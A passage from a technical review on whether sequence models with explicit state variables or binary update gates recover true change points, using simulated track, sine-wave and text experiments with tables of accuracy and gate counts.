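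To measure accuracy, researchers need data with known states and a way to match the model's labels to the true ones, because a model's "state 2" may be the true state 4. Wang and colleagues train a nearest-neighbour classifier to translate inferred states into true ones, then count how often the translation is right on new data. As a check, they assign each step to the state with the largest weight and compare the groups of steps with the true groups.

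One of their tests simulates a car on a track with four states, two straights and two turns. When the states changed sharply, their model identified the right one 88% of the time. The best rival, a switching system in which the car's position influences the next state, was right 96% of the time. When the transitions were gradual and random, their model scored 70%, the best rival 50%, and the switching system 43%. Their model still led on the stricter check, but agreement was low for every model (0.30 for theirs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

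Yet on both versions of the track, every model fitted the training observations almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. A model with an explicit state variable can therefore fit the data very well and still infer the wrong states. In recordings of mice whose behaviour had been labelled by experts, a version of the Gumbel model with a recurrent network fitted the movements better than a simpler linear version, but recovered the labelled states less accurately.

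Per-step accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model detects change points. Suppose a machine wears out halfway through a 200-hour run. A model that detects the change ten hours late is still right for 95% of the hours. A model that finds the right hour but gives the wrong state in ten isolated hours has the same accuracy, although it reports 20 false changes.

### Does an explicit switch mark the true change?

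A binary gate makes it clear whether an update took place. But training selects updates that lower the loss, so they don't necessarily mark the change points in the process.

In the vibration example, suppose a network stores the machine's typical reading, its loss is the squared prediction error, and each update adds a penalty of 0.1. If the true level shifts by 0.5 and the network does not update, the expected loss rises by 0.25 per reading, so a single reading is enough to offset the penalty for updating. If the level shifts by only 0.05, the loss rises by 0.0025 per reading, and offsetting the penalty takes 40 hourly readings. If the new stage lasts only 20 hours, the network minimizes its total loss by keeping the gate shut at a true change point.

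The opposite error, in which the gate opens without a change of stage, is just as easy to produce. Suppose the machine stays healthy but its readings rise by 0.02 an hour as it warms up. If each update resets the stored level to the current one, the policy with the lowest loss is to update every seven or eight hours, so the gate would open regularly.

One of Campos and colleagues' experiments comes close to this second case. Their networks were trained to classify sine waves by whether the period was between 5 and 6 milliseconds. Each wave's period was constant, so there were no change points. The table gives the average number of updates for the LSTM with a skipping gate, which was over 99% accurate in every case.

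| Price per update | Wave sampled 100 times | Wave sampled 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5 | 147.9 |
| 0.00001 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| 0.0001 | 12.7 | 19.9 |

The number of updates depends on the penalty for each update and, when there is no penalty, on the sampling rate. Campos and colleagues point out that many different sets of samples are enough to solve the task. The signal contains no events, but an analyst who treated each update as an event would count anywhere from 13 to 148.

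The hierarchical network's boundaries are similarly unstable. Kádár and colleagues retrained it with code from its developers and came close to the published result on a standard collection of news text (1.27 bits per character against 1.25, where lower is better), but they could not reproduce the published boundaries. They then varied the design, including the slope of the function whose output the boundary detector rounds to 0 or 1.

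| Version | Bits per character | First-layer boundaries | Second-layer boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.5 | 1.27 | 42% of steps | 9% of steps |
| Slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| Slope 0.125 | 1.28 | 41% | 23% |
| No connections from upper to lower layers | 1.28 | 64% | 28% |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |

Halving the slope from 0.5 to 0.25 left the predictions equally good but more than doubled the number of second-layer boundaries. Because the text was the same, at least one of these sets of boundaries must misrepresent its structure. The first layer did not mark one boundary per word in any version. Hwang and colleagues report that splitting English at spaces and similar characters gives chunks of about six bytes, so one boundary per word would mean boundaries at roughly 17% of steps.

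The table has one result for each version, so some of the differences may come from the random starting weights. That would not make the boundaries any more reliable as facts about the text. It would be worth training several copies of any such network and checking whether their switches agree before comparing those switches with changes in the world.

Marking a change is also harder when the change is not visible at once. GateL0RD's events were easy to locate from its inputs, since a ball bounces when it reaches a wall and control begins when the agent reaches the terminal. Wear in a machine shows up only over many noisy readings, so a network has to update its memory repeatedly as evidence builds up. The one-cell LSTM from the first example moved its cell 14 times to register a single change.

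If each of those moves incurred a penalty, the network might do better to ignore weak evidence and update only after an extreme reading. Its gate would then be closed most of the time and easy to interpret, but it would mark extreme readings, including those a healthy machine produces by chance. Foucault and Meyniel's sequences, in which a hidden probability occasionally jumps, would be a good test. One could train GateL0RD on them with several penalty strengths and count how many of its updates follow a jump within a few steps and how many fall elsewhere.
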